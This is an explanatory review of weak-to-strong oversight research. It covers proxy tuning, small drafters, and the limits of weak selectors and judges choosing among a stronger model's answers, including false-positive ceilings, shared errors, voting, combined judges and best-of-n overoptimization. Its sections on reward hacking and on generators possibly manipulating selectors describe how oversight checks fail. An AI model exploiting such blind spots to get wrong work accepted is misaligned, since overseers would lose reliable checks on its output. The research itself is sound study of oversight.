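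This method multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the ratio of the small tuned model's probability to the small untuned model's, then rescales the results to sum to one. Weak-to-strong search uses the same ratio to rank samples in a chunk-level beam search, whereas this method applies it to every token before any sampling. Suppose both the small untuned model and the large model give a good opening word a probability of 0.001. If tuning raised the small model's probability for that word to 0.9 and lowered all other words by the same factor, the large model's probability for it would also rise to 0.9.

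Liu and colleagues used proxy tuning to steer Llama 2 models of 13 and 70 billion parameters with a pair of 7-billion-parameter models. On tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety, this closed 91% of the gap between the untuned 13-billion-parameter model and its directly tuned version, and 88% of the gap for the 70-billion-parameter model. Results varied widely between tasks. With the larger model, steering closed about 97% of the gap in following instructions but only 53% in arithmetic word problems. The table gives the larger model's scores in percent. The last four rows use small models specialised for the task, and the two programming rows count a problem as solved if any of ten samples is correct.

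| Task | Small tuned model alone | Large model, untuned | Large model, proxy-tuned | Large model, directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (AlpacaFarm) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Arithmetic word problems, specialised | 40.6 | 9.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 55.8 | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Programming (CodexEval) | 68.9 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
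| Programming (DS-1000) | 53.6 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

On programming, the steered models usually did no better than the small specialist alone. The 13-billion-parameter model scored lower than the specialist on both benchmarks, and the larger model did on one. Liu and colleagues suspect that larger-scale general pretraining adds little once a model has specialised in code. Steering did transfer format very well. The small arithmetic specialist had learned to put its final answer after four hash symbols, and so did more than 99.7% of the steered models' answers, although the large models would hardly ever have written those symbols on their own.

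A more recent test used a smaller pair of models. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026) converted models to predict single bytes of text, so that models with different vocabularies could work together. They then steered the untuned Llama-3.1-8B with two versions of OLMo2, a 1-billion-parameter model. On grade-school mathematics, the large model scored 55.3%, the small tuned model 51.9% and the combination 76.6%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the figures were 27.8%, 35.2% and 59.5%. MMLU questions have four options, so the large model alone did barely better than guessing. The small model can't have supplied the knowledge behind a score of 59.5%, so the large model must have had it and needed help to use it, as optimists about elicitation would expect. On AlpacaEval, which tests instruction-following, the combination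 scored 33.5%, the same as the small tuned model.

*Well Begun is Half Done* describes Weak-to-Strong Decoding, in which a small model writes the opening and a large model takes over once the draft is predictable enough. By default, this happens when the average probability the large model assigns to six consecutive draft tokens reaches 0.8.

The method's designers first tested whether sampling from the large model would produce good openings. For more than 700 prompts, they compared the first 100 tokens of a well-aligned answer with nine openings written by the large model. The large model gave the aligned openings only middling probability, though they led to better answers. Best-of-n accordingly gained little on AlpacaEval, raising Llama-3.1-70B's length-controlled win rate from 2.5% to 5.7%, while openings by a tuned 3-billion-parameter model raised it to 23.7%.

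Some of that gain comes from the small model's own writing. Stricter rules for handing over, which leave more of the answer to the small model, improved the AlpacaEval scores considerably. In 57 of 100 sampled answers, the handover came when the small model was already partway through a detailed answer.

When one model writes the opening of another's answer, the opening transfers much less of the first model's ability than of its style. The small model solves 77.3% of GSM8K problems and Gemma-2-2B solves 33.6%. When the small model wrote the openings and Gemma-2-2B finished the solutions, they solved only 39.1%.

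Shifting and writing therefore depend less on the large model already producing good answers, because the small model can supply the right opening or format when the large model is very unlikely to. But the small model has to know enough to produce part of a good answer, not just recognise one. None of these experiments produced an ability that both models lacked.

The small model's mistakes also matter more. A poor selector choosing among four samples can return only something the large model wrote, but proxy tuning can make a bad token likely, and a bad draft becomes part of the answer. *Well Begun is Half Done* advises against very weak drafters because a nonsensical opening would mislead the large model. A person overseeing a more capable system could write the first page of its research plan, but this would help only if the person knew how a sound plan begins.

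## How well a weak selector tells right from wrong

A selector that judges finished answers has a true-positive rate, which is the share of right answers it accepts, and a false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers it accepts. These two rates and the generator's accuracy determine how much repeated sampling can achieve.

### The ceiling that wrong acceptances set

Iyengar derives an exact formula for a system that draws N answers and returns one at random from those the selector accepts. Let p be the chance that a sample is right, τ the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. The chance that a sample is both right and accepted is a = τp, and the chance that it is accepted at all is s = τp + f(1 − p). Then

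$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1 - s)^N\right)$$

The bracket is the chance that the selector accepts at least one of the N answers, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction a/s is the share of accepted answers that are right. Drawing more samples doesn't change this share, so it is a ceiling on the system's accuracy.

Suppose 5% of samples are right and the selector accepts 90% of the right ones, so a = 0.045. The table shows how often the system succeeds at different false-positive rates.

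| False-positive rate | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.5% | 35% | 82% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 25% | 32% | 32% |
| 0.3 | 4.5% | 13% | 14% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In every row, a hundred samples include a right answer 99.4% of the time, so the selector causes almost all the failures. In the last row, the selector accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so its acceptance carries no information and accuracy can't exceed the generator's own 5%.

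With one sample, the selector does slightly worse than no selector, because it rejects a tenth of the right answers and has nothing to replace them with. Iyengar found the same effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. When an agent made one attempt at each bug and a judge model filtered the results, the share of bugs fixed fell from 32.5% to 25.1%.

The ceiling is easier to reason about as odds. Among accepted answers,

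$$\frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\tau}{f}$$

If a generator is right 5% of the time, the odds that an answer is right are 1 to 19. To raise those odds to 9 to 1, so that 90% of accepted answers are right, the selector must be 171 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. If the generator is right once in a thousand samples, the required ratio is about 9,000. A proof checker can reach that ratio, but a judge that accepts one in a hundred wrong answers can reach at most 100.

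The formula assumes that, on a given task, whether one sample is right and accepted is independent of the others. Iyengar warns that duplicate or near-duplicate answers break this assumption and may bias the results, especially when N is large. If fifty samples contain the same faulty program, a test suite will accept all fifty or none.

The rates also vary between tasks, so applying the formula to each task and then averaging the results can give a very different answer from applying it to the average rates. Suppose a test suite accepts no wrong programs on nine out of ten tasks and every wrong program on the tenth. In the example above, the ceiling would then be 100% on nine of the tasks and about 5% on the tenth, for an average of 90%. Applying the formula to the average false-positive rate of 0.1 would give a ceiling of only 32%.

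For best-of-n, the limit depends instead on how often the answers with the very highest scores are right. That rate can be higher or lower than the rate among all answers that would pass a threshold.

### Programs that pass the tests and still fail

An early study of software tests showed this ceiling clearly. HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short programming tasks, each with a few tests written by people. Other researchers later added many more tests to make HumanEval+ and MBPP+. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the original tests as the selector and the extended ones to judge which programs were correct. They sampled at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

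One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the extended ones.

Weaker generators did worse even after selection, because a larger share of their accepted programs was wrong. In many cases, a weaker model's accepted programs were right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so the model could never match GPT-4o by sampling more, even if every program it submitted had passed the tests. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

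Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. They gave the system 1 point for a working program, nothing if no program passed, and a penalty for a faulty program that passed. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison, and with a high enough penalty it was zero attempts.

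The limit is this low because the generator solves the easy tasks in its first few attempts, and programs that pass on the remaining tasks are more likely to be faulty. The generator itself doesn't get worse over repeated attempts. With a penalty of 4, submitting a program that is right with probability q earns q − 4(1 − q) points on average, which is positive only if q is above 0.8. For programs accepted in later attempts, q is often below 0.8.

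The often-quoted finding that fewer than ten samples are best therefore depends on the penalty for a mistake. The best number also varied between models. For the Code Llama and Command families, the share of accepted programs that were faulty rose slowly with the number of samples, so the best number was much higher, particularly when the penalty was small. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

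### Better generators make more convincing mistakes

The false-positive rate depends on both the selector and the generator, because different generators make different mistakes. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025; a different team from the one behind weak-to-strong search) used each of 15 models as both generator and selector and measured the rate for every pairing. The models, GPT-4o and 14 open ones with between 2 and 72 billion parameters, answered about 4,400 questions from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language.

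Each generator wrote 64 answers per question, and each selector judged 8 of them, half right and half wrong where possible. The selector did not see the correct answer. It reasoned in writing and then gave a verdict of correct or incorrect.

Selectors recognised right answers fairly reliably whichever model wrote them, but stronger generators' mistakes were much harder to catch. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers written by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those written by Qwen3-32B. If half the answers in a pool were right and Qwen2.5-72B accepted all of those, right answers would still make up only 76% of the answers it accepted from Llama-3.1-8B and 55% of those it accepted from Qwen3-32B.

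The weaker models made more visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger models tended to make an early error, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. When Zhou and colleagues had a separate model look for surface errors, it found fewer in the stronger models' work.

Iyengar found the same trend with software tests. On HumanEval+, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Across 17 generators, ranking by accuracy gave almost the same order as ranking by how often their wrong programs passed.

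This result can hold alongside Stroebl and colleagues' report of more false positives from weaker generators on the same benchmark, because the two measure different shares and stronger generators write fewer wrong programs. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accepted.

Suppose a selector accepts every right answer. If a weak generator is right 20% of the time and the selector accepts 5% of its wrong answers, then out of 100 answers the selector accepts 20 right and 4 wrong, so 17% of the accepted answers are wrong. If a strong generator is right 90% of the time and the selector accepts 30% of its wrong answers, then out of 100 answers the selector accepts 90 right and 3 wrong. Only 3% of the accepted answers are wrong, even though the selector is six times as likely to accept any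 given wrong answer.

The strong generator loses this advantage on problems it usually gets wrong. If it is right only 20% of the time and its mistakes remain as convincing as before, the selector accepts 20 right answers and 24 wrong ones. More than half of the accepted answers are wrong, compared with 17% for the weak generator at the same accuracy. People who expect to oversee AI systems on very hard tasks worry about this combination of low accuracy and convincing mistakes, which a strong generator's average accuracy does not show.

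Some of the apparent decline in selectors can be corrected by setting a separate passing score for each generator. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models scored answers by an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to problems from MATH-500, a subset of the MATH benchmark. With the same passing score for both generators, 16 of the 19 passed more of the larger model's wrong answers, but its right answers also scored higher. When Iyengar set each generator's passing score so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 passed more of the larger model's wrong answers, about what chance would produce.

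A uniform rise in scores doesn't harm best-of-n either, because best-of-n compares answers from the same generator. But a test suite that returns only pass or fail has no passing score to adjust. The selectors in Zhou and colleagues' experiments also gave only verdicts, not scores. They became somewhat more likely to accept right answers as generators improved, so a general shift towards acceptance may explain part of their result too.

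### When a small selector matches a large one

Zhou and colleagues also compared a small selector, Qwen2.5-7B, with a larger one, GPT-4o. For each generator, they kept only the answers that the selector accepted and measured how much this raised the share of correct answers. If a selector rejected every answer, they used the generator's unfiltered accuracy.

The small selector did nearly as well as the large one on very easy problems, on very hard problems, and when the generator was strong. But in these cases both selectors helped little. On mathematics, neither usually raised accuracy by more than about 10 percentage points. The small gap between them is therefore weak evidence that small selectors are good enough for strong generators.

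On easy problems, there are few errors to remove, and even a weak selector accepts most of the right answers. On hard problems, larger selectors are hardly better than smaller ones. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected) levelled off at about 65% in mathematics, compared with 50% for guessing. On hard ordinary-language reasoning problems, it was below 50%.

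Selectors often judged an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing the results, which works only if they can solve it. In a sample of right answers that selectors wrongly rejected on hard problems, 39% of the rejections involved a mistake in the selector's own solution. For these models, judging often depended more on the ability to solve than optimists about the generator-verifier gap suppose. On problems of medium difficulty, the ability to judge rose almost linearly with the ability to solve.

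Selection helped generators of weak to middling ability most, whose mistakes were common and easy to detect. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B beat Gemma2-9B by 10.3 points before selection and by only 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. This result is useful to someone who wants to save money by running a smaller generator, but it is less encouraging for using a weak selector to improve a strong generator.

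By late 2026, all of these models were well behind the best available. Newer selectors are better, but so are newer generators, and the relevant comparison is between a selector and a stronger generator.

### Mistakes that the generator and selector share

A selector's false-positive rate averages over many kinds of mistake. If the selector tends to miss the mistakes the generator tends to make, the generator will keep producing wrong answers that the selector accepts.

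In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) created this situation on purpose by adding one false statement to the description of a programming task, for example that an input list would always be sorted. They did not change the task itself or the hidden tests used to judge whether a program was correct. The generator wrote 64 programs, and a selector that had read the same description wrote its own tests to choose among them. For comparison, they also tried the original description and one with a true but irrelevant statement added.

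The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+.

| | Original description | With a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| First program correct | 83.7% | 69.4% |
| At least one of 64 correct | 90.5% | 84.0% |
| Selected program correct | 85.8% | 72.0% |
| Selection shortfall | 4.7 points | 12.0 points |

The false statement made correct programs scarcer and made the selector miss more of those that remained. Slightly more than half of the 13.8-point fall in final accuracy came from these additional misses. The selection shortfall grew in all 11 combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.4 to 8.4 points.

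He and colleagues traced the cause to the selector's tests. A selector that accepted the false statement wrote fewer tests that could disprove it. On one task, a faulty program found the first even number in a list and treated every later number as even too. None of the selector's tests contained a list of odd and even numbers that would have exposed the fault, so the system chose this program over a correct one in the same pool. When He and colleagues kept the same programs and removed the false statement only from the selector's instructions, all three selectors they tried made fewer such mistakes.

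They then compared ways of recovering the missed programs, using a 7-billion-parameter model whose selected programs were correct 77.0% of the time. Letting the same selector write more tests raised this to 78.0%, while sampling more programs lowered it to 76.7%. Giving the selector's tests less influence raised it to 81.1%, and adding an auditor that checked programs for robustness without relying on the false statement raised it to at most 82.4%. A correct program was present for 89.9% of the tasks, so even the best method recovered less than half of the shortfall.

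This is a small, measured version of the danger that Bowkis and colleagues described, in which many pieces of AI-written research rest on one mistaken assumption. The results show that more effort from the same selector is a poor remedy, and that even a modest second opinion can help if it doesn't share the error. They don't measure how often such false beliefs arise on their own, because the experimenters planted this one.

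Models can also share mistakes without being told anything false, since developers train them on similar data. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far the models' answers to multiple-choice questions agreed beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}}$$

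Here c is the rate at which two models agree, counting wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same. A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means that they always agree.

Nine models then judged the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models that resembled it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% against 41%.

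Accurate models resemble one another partly because they are accurate, so Goel and colleagues also adjusted for accuracy. Similarity and marks were still correlated, at 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. Similarity mattered more for the smaller judges. This is what one would expect if judges pass the mistakes they would have made themselves, though the evidence is a correlation across models, not an experiment.

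These results suggest that a small model from the generator's own family, though convenient, may be a bad selector. A model from a different family might catch more of the generator's errors even if it were less capable overall. Goel and colleagues also found that leading models' errors became more alike as the models improved, which would make a selector that catches them harder to find.

### Voting, and asking the judge again

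Majority voting, a common selector, uses no judge. Brown and colleagues found that it stopped improving on mathematics long before coverage did, and Bay and Yearick (2026) explain why in *When More Sampling Hurts*. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, right or wrong. Accuracy on a benchmark therefore approaches the share of problems on which the most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick argue that the vote has usually settled within a few dozen samples.

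Suppose a model gives the right answer in 30% of its samples and spreads the rest thinly over many wrong answers. With enough samples, the vote almost always picks the right answer. If one wrong answer instead takes 40% of the samples, the vote almost always picks that answer, so more sampling lowers accuracy from the 30% that a single sample would achieve. On a benchmark that contains both kinds of problem, accuracy can rise at first and then fall as samples are added.

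Asking a judge about the same answer several times has a similar limit. Iyengar models each answer as having its own probability of convincing a judge. With enough verdicts, a majority vote accepts the answers that convince the judge more than half the time and rejects the rest. Extra verdicts therefore correct the judge's occasional mistakes when most wrong answers are unconvincing, but when many are convincing, they make it more certain that those answers will be accepted.

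In one of Iyengar's examples, a judge has a 75% chance of accepting each of 60% of the wrong answers, and a 5% chance of accepting each of the others. A single verdict accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a majority vote over many verdicts accepts 60%. If the judge always accepts the same 90% of right answers and always rejects the other 10%, extra verdicts don't change the true-positive rate. With a generator that is right 40% of the time, the ceiling, which is the share of accepted answers that are right, then falls from 56% to 50%. Extra verdicts lower the ceiling whenever they increase the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for right answers.

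Results with real judges depended on the subject. Iyengar used published verdicts by eight judge models on answers from Llama-3.1-70B, treating each call as going to one of the eight at random. On MATH-500, one call accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. Taking the majority of nine calls raised these figures to 96% and 53% and hardly changed the system's accuracy. About a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

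Results were better on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Nine calls cut the share of wrong answers accepted by a quarter and slightly raised the share of right answers accepted. With 64 samples, the system's accuracy rose by 4.8 points. A forecast based on the judges' average rates would have been 10 points, which is too high because the judges' reliability varied with the difficulty of the question.

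### Weighing many weak selectors

The best-developed reply to these findings is to combine many poor selectors so that their mistakes cancel. In the first example of this section, a selector with a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3 had a ceiling of 14%. Suppose a system uses three such selectors with independent errors and accepts an answer only if all three accept it. Each acceptance triples the odds that the answer is right, so the odds rise from 1:19 to 27:19 and the ceiling rises to 59%. If all three selectors always make the same mistakes, the ceiling stays at 14%.

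Saad-Falcon and colleagues' system, Weaver, applies this idea to 33 reward models and judge models. Averaging their scores works poorly because some are much more accurate than others. Weights chosen using a full set of known correct answers beat the plain average by up to 11.2 points, but anyone who had those answers would have little need for selection. Weaver therefore estimates each selector's reliability using almost no known answers.

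It first turns every score into a vote to accept or reject and discards the least useful selectors. It then looks at how often each pair votes the same way. If selectors i and j err independently, the chance that both accept an answer is

$$P(\text{both accept}) = \tau_i \tau_j\, p + f_i f_j\, (1 - p)$$

The left side can be counted directly from the votes. A small set of questions with known answers, about 1% of the total, gives an estimate of p. Each pair of selectors provides equations like this one, and Weaver searches for the rates that best fit them all. For example, suppose half the answers are right and two selectors each accept half of all answers. By chance, both would accept the same answer 25% of the time. If they do so 34% of the time, true-positive rates of 0.8 and false-positive rates of 0.2 would explain it.

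Finally, Weaver uses the estimated rates to calculate the probability that each answer is right, and returns the one with the highest probability. The table shows how it performed on 100 samples per question from Llama 3.3 70B. The average covers MATH-500, the hardest GPQA questions (GPQA Diamond) and two sets of exam questions.

| Method | GPQA Diamond | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
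| First sample | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Top-ranked single reward model | 49.7% | 72.7% |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Perfect selector | 81.0% | 91.9% |

The average selection shortfall fell from 19.7 points with voting to 4.2 with Weaver. This put Llama slightly ahead of o3-mini, OpenAI's reasoning model, which averaged 86.7% with one answer per question. Together, individually poor selectors found most of the right answers the generator produced.

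Weaver depends on the assumption that selectors err independently. It treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, so if several selectors share a bias, such as favoring long or confident answers, it may overestimate their reliability. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that gains shrank as they added selectors, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how quickly this can happen. When n votes have an average correlation of ρ with one another, averaging them reduces random error only as much as

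$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

independent votes would. With ρ = 0.2, 33 selectors are worth about 4.5 independent ones, and no number of selectors is worth more than 5. Bay and Yearick apply the formula to a different problem, estimating a model's accuracy from repeated attempts, and note that Kohli has used it for panels of judge models. It covers only random error. A bias that every selector shares remains after any amount of averaging.

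Weaver's selectors were also weak only in that they were unreliable. Many were about as large as the generator, with up to 72 billion parameters. In a smaller test, with selectors of at most 8 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter generator, Weaver averaged 70.0%, compared with 57.2% for voting. Neither test paired small selectors with a much stronger generator.

For a third version, Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a selector of only 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's scores on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. It kept about 98% of Weaver's performance on GPQA Diamond with a tiny fraction of the compute. A very small selector can judge a 70-billion-parameter model's answers well on a narrow range of questions, but this one needed scores from the large selectors for its training.

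Weaver also had trouble on AIMO 2024, a harder mathematics competition, because the generator produced so few right answers. Drawing more samples helped by producing more right answers. This fits the odds formula, in which a selector has to be better at telling right from wrong when right answers are rarer.

In Iyengar's analysis, choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score reached 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA it reached only about 43%, less than the 46% to 49% from consulting one judge once. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' much higher GPQA figure comes from a newer generator, more samples and a smaller set of questions, so the two results don't conflict directly, but they leave it uncertain how well the method carries over to other settings.

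### Measuring a selector before relying on it

On MATH-500, the combined score selected better than a single judge, and extra verdicts did not help. With the same judges and the same combined score on GPQA, a single judge did better and extra verdicts helped. This fits Davidson and colleagues' argument that the generator-verifier gap covers several distinct phenomena. A selector's record in one subject is a poor guide to its false-positive rate in another.

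Iyengar proposes measuring the rates before deciding how to use a selector. In most of the tests, the method drew 32 samples per task on half of a benchmark's tasks and used the known answers to estimate how often the generator was right and the selector mistaken. It then chose a plan for the other half, including which generator to use, how many answers to draw and how strict to be, among other things. Across seven benchmarks, the best version of the method came within 0.65 points of the best plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest generator or always making nine judge calls, lost at least 2.5 points on at least one benchmark.

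A stricter passing score helps only when there are other answers to fall back on. On the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, the method learned to ignore the judge when the agent made one attempt, to apply a lenient passing score with two attempts, and to apply a stricter one with four or more.

These measurements go out of date when the generator changes, because a better generator makes different mistakes. They also require tasks that resemble the real ones and have known answers. A software company can get such tasks by writing more thorough tests for a few hundred past tasks. A committee reviewing research plans would need to know which past plans were sound, including those it had misjudged.

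## When choosing harder makes the choice worse

When a selector only accepts or rejects answers, extra samples don't raise the limit on how good the chosen answer can be. Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring of n samples, so each extra sample makes the choice stricter. With 10 samples, the returned answer comes from roughly the top tenth by score, and with 1,000, from roughly the top thousandth. If the highest scores are misleading, drawing more samples can make the returned answer worse, even though nobody has trained the generator to exploit the selector. In this situation, called overoptimization, the proxy reward (the selector's score) keeps rising while the true reward (the quality one wants) falls.

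### When the error is pure noise

Random error alone doesn't cause a fall. Suppose an answer's score is its quality V plus an error X, and that the two are independent and each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the average quality of answers with score s, which in this case becomes

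$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid V + X = s] = s \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V) + \operatorname{Var}(X)}$$

The variances are equal here, so half of any high score is quality and half is luck.

| Samples | Score of the chosen answer | Quality of the chosen answer | Quality with a perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
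| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The score overstates quality more as n grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. But quality still rises with every extra sample. With a noisier selector, whose error has three times the variance of quality, the top-scoring of 100 samples has a quality of only about 1.25, and more samples would still help.

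### When more samples do harm

Quality can fall if the selector's largest errors favour bad answers. Suppose a generator is right in 30% of its samples, and the selector ranks every right answer above the ordinary wrong ones. One sample in 500, however, contains a persuasive trick, such as an invented citation. These answers are wrong, but the selector ranks them above everything else. Best-of-n then succeeds only if the batch contains a right answer and no trick, which has probability

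$$0.998^{n} - 0.698^{n}$$

This is 30% for one sample, peaks at about 97% for 15, then falls to 82% for 100 and 14% for 1,000. A developer who tested the selector on 100 ordinary samples would have an 82% chance of seeing no trick.

Errors that have nothing to do with quality can also cause a fall if they are sometimes enormous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, distinguish light-tailed errors, such as normal ones, from heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are much less rare. Formally, an error X is heavy-tailed if

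$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0$$

An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Kwa and colleagues consider a system that accepts only answers scoring above a threshold, with errors independent of quality. Under some further technical conditions, the effect of raising the threshold depends on the error's tail. If the error is light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of accepted answers grows without bound. If the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, average quality returns to that of an unselected answer, because an extremely high score then almost always comes from a huge error and is no evidence of quality.

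Best-of-n with many samples should behave similarly, because it also keeps only answers with extreme scores. As n grows, quality could rise and then fall back to the generator's average. It can't fall below that average while the selector's error is independent of quality, because a better answer is then at least as likely to get the top score as a worse one. So if best-of-n does worse than a random pick, the selector's errors must favour bad answers, as they do in the tricks example.

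Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two real reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Most of their tests suggested light tails, though one was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model would score very highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers. The generator's probability of writing it was about e^−1340, so best-of-n would never draw such a text in practice.

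This is reassuring about extreme scores, but quality could still fall. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed, and that errors in real reward models are probably not independent of quality.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements in 2022, with models that are now long out of date. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by which one the gold model scored higher, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. A 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 generated new answers, a proxy chose among them, and the gold model scored the choice.

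They measured the strength of selection by the KL divergence between the distribution of chosen answers and the generator's own. For best-of-n, this depends only on n:

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

If an answer scores higher than a share u of the generator's samples, best-of-n makes it n·u^(n−1) times as likely as it is in a single sample. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the answers best-of-n returns gives the formula. The KL divergence is about 1.4 for 10 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000, so making selection much stronger takes many times more samples.

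With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward R followed a simple law:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here α sets how fast the reward rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. The reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). Gao and colleagues chose this form using data for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with up to 60,000 and found that it predicted the results well.

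With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the law predicts that the reward peaks at 1.0 with about 150 samples. It is still 0.95 with 1,000 samples, about seven times the best number, and falls to 0.66 with 60,000. Halving β doubles the peak reward and moves the peak to about 24 million samples, far more than anyone would draw. A modest improvement in the selector can therefore remove the problem in practice. In the example of the tricks, the reward falls much more steeply because the selector's errors are concentrated among the answers it scores highest.

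Larger proxies had smaller values of β, and their peaks came later and higher. More training data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization. But proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Weak evidence suggested that two proxies with equal accuracy on held-out comparisons resist overoptimization equally well, whether that accuracy came from size or data.

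A stronger generator did not make the problem worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter generator with a 6-billion-parameter one, selection helped less because the answers were already better. The gold reward still peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores barely changed. They tested only these two generator sizes, but they used proxies as small as 12 million parameters, so the result is directly relevant to weak selectors for strong generators.

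Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may give longer answers higher scores even where extra length no longer helps. The experiment uses the gold model in place of human judges, so it can't show what happens when human judges are themselves misled. The generators also weren't capable enough to manipulate a selector on purpose, and Gao and colleagues warn that such manipulation could break the law they found.

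### Whether the curve has only one peak

Khalaf and colleagues look for a general rule about the shape of the curve. For best-of-n and some related methods, they state a theorem that the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once as selection gets stronger. The curve can therefore have four shapes:

- it rises throughout;
- it rises and then falls, the usual picture of overoptimization;
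- it falls and then rises;
- it falls from the start.

They present the theorem as proof that "reward hacking", their name for overoptimization, is inevitable. But a curve that only rises also satisfies the theorem, so the theorem doesn't show that the curve must fall.

The theorem is also too broad as stated, because it allows any bounded true reward. If the example of the tricks also included a rare kind of right answer, one sample in 100,000, that outscored even the tricks, the chance of success would still rise to 97% with 15 samples and fall to about 5% with 5,000, but it would then climb to nearly 100% with a million, so the curve would change direction twice. For best-of-n, the theorem's conclusion does hold if average quality changes direction at most once as the score increases. This is plausible for many reward models, but someone would have to check it.

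Their remedy, HedgeTune, looks for the peak. It takes a collection of answers with both proxy and true scores and converts each proxy score to a percentile u between 0 and 1. Let r(u) be the average true reward of answers at that percentile. The best n is then the one at which a slight increase would neither help nor hurt:

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

HedgeTune solves this equation numerically. If the curve has several turning points, the equation has several solutions, and some of them are low points.

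The same approach can tune "soft" best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random, favouring high scores. An answer with score s gets a weight of e^(λs). With λ = 0 every answer is equally likely to be picked, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Soft best-of-n can therefore draw many samples without always taking the top-scoring one.

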